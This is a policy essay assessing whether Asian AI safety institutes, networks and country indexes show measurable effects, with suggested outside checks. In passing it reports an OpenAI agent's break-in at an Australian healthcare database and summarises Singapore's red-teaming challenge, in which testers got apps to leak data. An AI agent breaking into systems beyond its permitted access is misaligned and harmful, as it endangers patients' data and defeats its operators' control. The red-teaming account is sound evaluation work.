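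Networks are harder to judge because they seldom decide anything themselves. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests a modest standard for coordination without strong institutions, which is that it should do measurably better than the status quo. Mengesha also argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails, which is a good reason to measure how quickly a network passes on warnings. The current standard is low, since other countries waited three months to hear about the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian healthcare database.

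### Japan, Singapore and the International Network

These three have published enough to try the procedure on.

Japan's institute has the fullest record of activity. In the year to March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute issued guides, held meetings on AI security that 11 industry groups joined, and drew about 100 people to a public session on its testing tool. *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, the institute's report to the Cabinet Office, also puts guides and tools first. Besides these, the institute's output includes work on standards. Its staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards, which will matter if certifiers and companies adopt them.

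The closest thing to a documented effect is that a ministry's security subcommittee used the institute's survey of attacks as reference material. This shows that officials had the survey, but not that they changed a rule because of it. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the institute helps to update, reached version 1.2 in March 2026. If a test result led to any of the changes in that version, the study group's papers should show it.

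The institute's stated aim makes its success harder to judge. According to Murakami (村上), its purpose is to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. But AI use could grow quickly without the institute's help, or slow down because the institute had found a real danger.

Singapore's institute has published more test results. Its publications include *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). For the challenge, people from 14 countries tried to make AI apps leak data in English and regional languages. They found that the apps behaved inconsistently and protected data poorly in several languages. It is unclear whether the suppliers fixed the leaks. The institute could find out by repeating the attacks on the same apps six months later, which would cost much less than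 the original challenge.

The International Network's one clear effect has been to improve a measurement. Without its partners' results, Singapore would probably have kept an arithmetic score that was six points too low. There is no sign that a joint test has stopped or delayed a product. The July 2025 exercise could hardly have done so, because its report did not name the models.

ASEAN AI Safe has no results to judge yet. A cheap first test would be a drill in which the secretariat sends all eleven members a mock warning about a hospital chatbot on a Friday afternoon and counts how many health ministries have received it by Monday. The secretariat would repeat the drill six months later.

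### The search for a changed decision

There appears to be no public case of a developer changing a model, or a ministry rejecting a product, because of an Asian institute's finding. Regulators have had clearer effects, such as the Korean privacy commission's suspension of DeepSeek downloads.

South Korea's competition to build national AI models is the best place to look for an institute's effect. The Korean institute says it evaluates every model in the competition for performance and safety every six months, in a statement quoted in a 2026 LessWrong essay by Ajay, a research engineer in Tokyo. Each team that survived the August 2026 round gets the use of 1,000 advanced chips, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won (27 million dollars), according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026).

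The science ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' opinions. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that the users' scores had the most influence on the result. The gap between the best and worst of the four teams was 5 points on users' opinions, 4 on benchmarks and 2.4 on expert assessment. Motif, which was eliminated, had the highest score of the four on a leading international index. The January round was decided by whether the models were original, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

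The ministry praised one winner, LG AI Research, for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, so safety may have affected the experts' marks. But the published scoring had no separate category for safety, and nothing public shows that the institute's tests helped or hurt any team. The ministry could fix this in the next round by setting a minimum safety score and publishing how the institute measured it.

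The institutes are silent partly because they are new. India announced its institute less than two years ago, and ASEAN AI Safe has barely begun. Japan's institute is nearly three years old, so its age explains less, although it only recently began to build its own capacity to test models.

Secrecy matters most in Korea, where the institute kept its results closed until June 2026. A developer that quietly fixes a fault before release also has little reason to credit the tester. But secrecy can also prevent test results from having an effect, since buyers can't act on results they never see. It is also a poor excuse when the government is the buyer, because a health ministry, for example, can announce that it delayed a chatbot after a failed test without publishing the test questions.

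An institute that has finished only a few tests would have few effects to show even if it worked well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test in ten changes a decision and half of those changes become public. The chance of having no public case is then 36 per cent after 20 tests (0.95²⁰) but only 5 per cent after 60, when it would suggest that something was wrong. Asian institutes should therefore publish how many tests they have finished, even when they can't publish the results.

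### What the country comparisons count

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most detailed country comparison of 2026, covering 24 countries but deliberately not ranking them. Researchers from Renmin University, Beijing-AISI and Cambridge led a search of public records up to 31 August. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, which cover institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. A chart shows each country's tiers without combining them into a total. The World Internet Conference (2026) plans to publish a report every year, so later editions could show which countries improve.

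Eight of the 24 countries are in East, South-East or South Asia, and the researchers discuss results mainly by income group. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are in the high-income group, which was the best prepared overall. China, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam are in the upper-middle-income group, which did better on institutions and monitoring than on accountability and cooperation. India is in a group with Egypt and Ethiopia that was weak on technical evaluation, but an average of three such different countries is poor evidence of India's own performance.

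The indicator for international participation counts memberships and meetings, so a country can reach the second-highest tier without having tested anything. It qualifies by taking part in multilateral talks, belonging to the main AI standards committee and having hosted one AI governance conference. India's summit in February 2026 would satisfy the last condition. More than half of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers on this indicator, compared with about a quarter on incident reporting and fewer than 30 per cent on sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders.

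Some of the 130 questions come much closer to measuring effects. They include whether an authority has suspended an AI system, whether foreign institutions use a country's benchmarks, and whether the government acted on an audit of its own AI use. Someone judging an institute should start with those answers. But a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so an institute that improved models without any public record of it would look the same as one that did nothing.

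An earlier study by some of the same people, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, 2025), did rank countries. It gave 40 countries scores out of 100 based on their institutions, rules, research, international participation, exposure to incidents and planning for existential risks. For participation, it counted how many of ten statements, meetings and other initiatives each country had joined.

| Country | Rank | Score | Initiatives joined, out of ten |
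|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 72.7 | 7 |
| South Korea | 4 | 70.3 | 7 |
| Japan | 5 | 66.6 | 6 |
| Singapore | 6 | 65.1 | 8 |
| India | 15 | 27.5 | 3 |
| Malaysia | 22 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 26 | 23.9 | 2 |
| Thailand | 27 | 22.9 | 0 |

Two of the ten initiatives were about military AI, which none of these institutes tests. South Korea came fourth less than three months after its institute opened. China got credit for a national institution with no dedicated staff. Argentina joined none of the ten initiatives but finished two places above India. Its listed AI safety institution is a unit of the security ministry that uses AI to fight crime.

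Countries rank differently depending on what an index counts. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. China came second with 71.4 points, and India and Japan were in the next group, which scored between 45 and 58. South Korea and Singapore were not among the eight countries in the top two groups. China's central government and the city of Shanghai back the center, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). That backing is a reason to check the indicators on which China did best, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

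Indexes are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking countries, as the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argued. The most consistent gap is between what governments promise and what they do. The Global Center on AI Governance found across 135 countries, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, that laws and commitments were spreading faster than the means to enforce them.

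### Whether Japan lacks money or careers

Ajay argues, against the common view, that more money won't help AI safety in Japan until the country chooses a speciality. He says Singapore has concentrated on verification, or checking what AI systems do in use, so researchers know what they would work on there. Japan has made no similar choice, so a good researcher can't see what career would follow a move to Tokyo. Ajay's employer is building a test environment for frontier models under contract with the Japanese institute and the Cabinet Office, so he knows the institute well but also has an interest in its decisions.

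Some of the institute's record supports him. It received its 8.8 billion yen well before it had the staff to spend it on. Its research output also looks thin for an institute of about 30 people. By March 2026 it had turned its survey of attacks into an academic paper and was preparing another on analysing policy documents, but most of its publications were guides. That would probably matter to a young researcher who wants to build a reputation.

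Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Ajay complains that the institute's staff are missing from panels at some international events, but they spoke at the India summit and helped to run a forum in Hiroshima. The government has also begun to choose priorities, since its second Basic Plan emphasises evaluating powerful models and their cybersecurity skills. The institute partly blames civil-service pay, which is also a money problem, but a bigger budget doesn't solve it if the rules stop the institute from spending the money on salaries.

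Ajay's evidence that other countries do better also mostly describes activity. He notes that Philippine researchers were invited to speak to lawmakers, and that the research organisation FAR.AI decided to open an office in Singapore. He admits he can't show that Singapore's strategy caused FAR.AI's decision.

Ajay is probably right that Japan needs better research careers, but wrong to treat money as secondary while pay rules still limit hiring. The next two years should help settle the question. If the institute fills its posts once it can pay more, salaries were the main obstacle. If researchers turn down good offers or leave after a year, Ajay's explanation looks better. The institute could help by publishing how many people apply, how long researchers stay and where they go next.

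### Whether Seoul and Tokyo now lead

Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, are much more optimistic. They argue that for at least 18 months the most important decisions on AI governance will come from Seoul and Tokyo. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and the US relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. South Korea and Japan are developing laws, detailed rules and new institutions at the same time. Korean law also applies to foreign AI systems that affect the Korean market, and Korean and Japanese companies supply memory chips and silicon wafers that the AI industry needs.

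Haggard and McKinney make a good argument about who is writing rules, but they offer little evidence that the rules work. They name no developer that changed a model because of a Korean or Japanese test. They write that Japan's institute now evaluates frontier models, but in March 2026 the institute was still planning its test environment, and Ajay's company was still building one later in the year. They also accept that it is unclear whether the institutes will have the technical staff, legal authority and access to companies they need.

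Ajay and the two former diplomats can therefore both be right. A country can write influential rules before it has good testers, because drafting rules takes lawyers and officials, and Japan and South Korea have many of both. The rules will then depend on tests that someone else designed, probably in English. Foreign governments that want to copy the Korean system should wait until the ministry has acted on test results.

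### Warning signs from outside

An outsider can check several things without seeing any confidential results.

Unfilled posts are a good first thing to check. Readers can compare Japan's target of 60 staff by March 2027 with the headcount in the institute's next report. Public hiring is slow, so a post that stays empty for six months means little. If an institute advertises the same job three times in a year, the pay or the job itself is probably wrong.

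A guide that nobody cites a year after publication has probably not changed much. Citations could appear in tenders, ministry papers or companies' technical documents. Download counts are a poor substitute because people download many guides they never read. For a free tool, the public code repository shows when the institute last updated it and whether outsiders report faults; if nobody reports any, the tool usually lacks users.

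Repeated launches are a worse sign, because they produce good publicity without any testing. Officials said both ASEAN AI Safe and India's institute had been established, then months later described them as unfinished. Delays are normal in new organisations, but a second launch should come with a budget, a named director or a finished test.

Test results deserve little trust if the institute doesn't publish its methods. An institute has good reason to hide prompts that would help an attacker, but it has no good reason to hide the number of questions, the model version or the scoring rule. These are the details to look for as the Korean institute begins to publish its results.

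An institute that publishes only favourable test results is also suspicious. If one product in five has a serious fault that a competent test would find, the chance that 20 products in a row pass is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). An institute with that record is probably choosing easy products, using weak tests or not publishing the failures.
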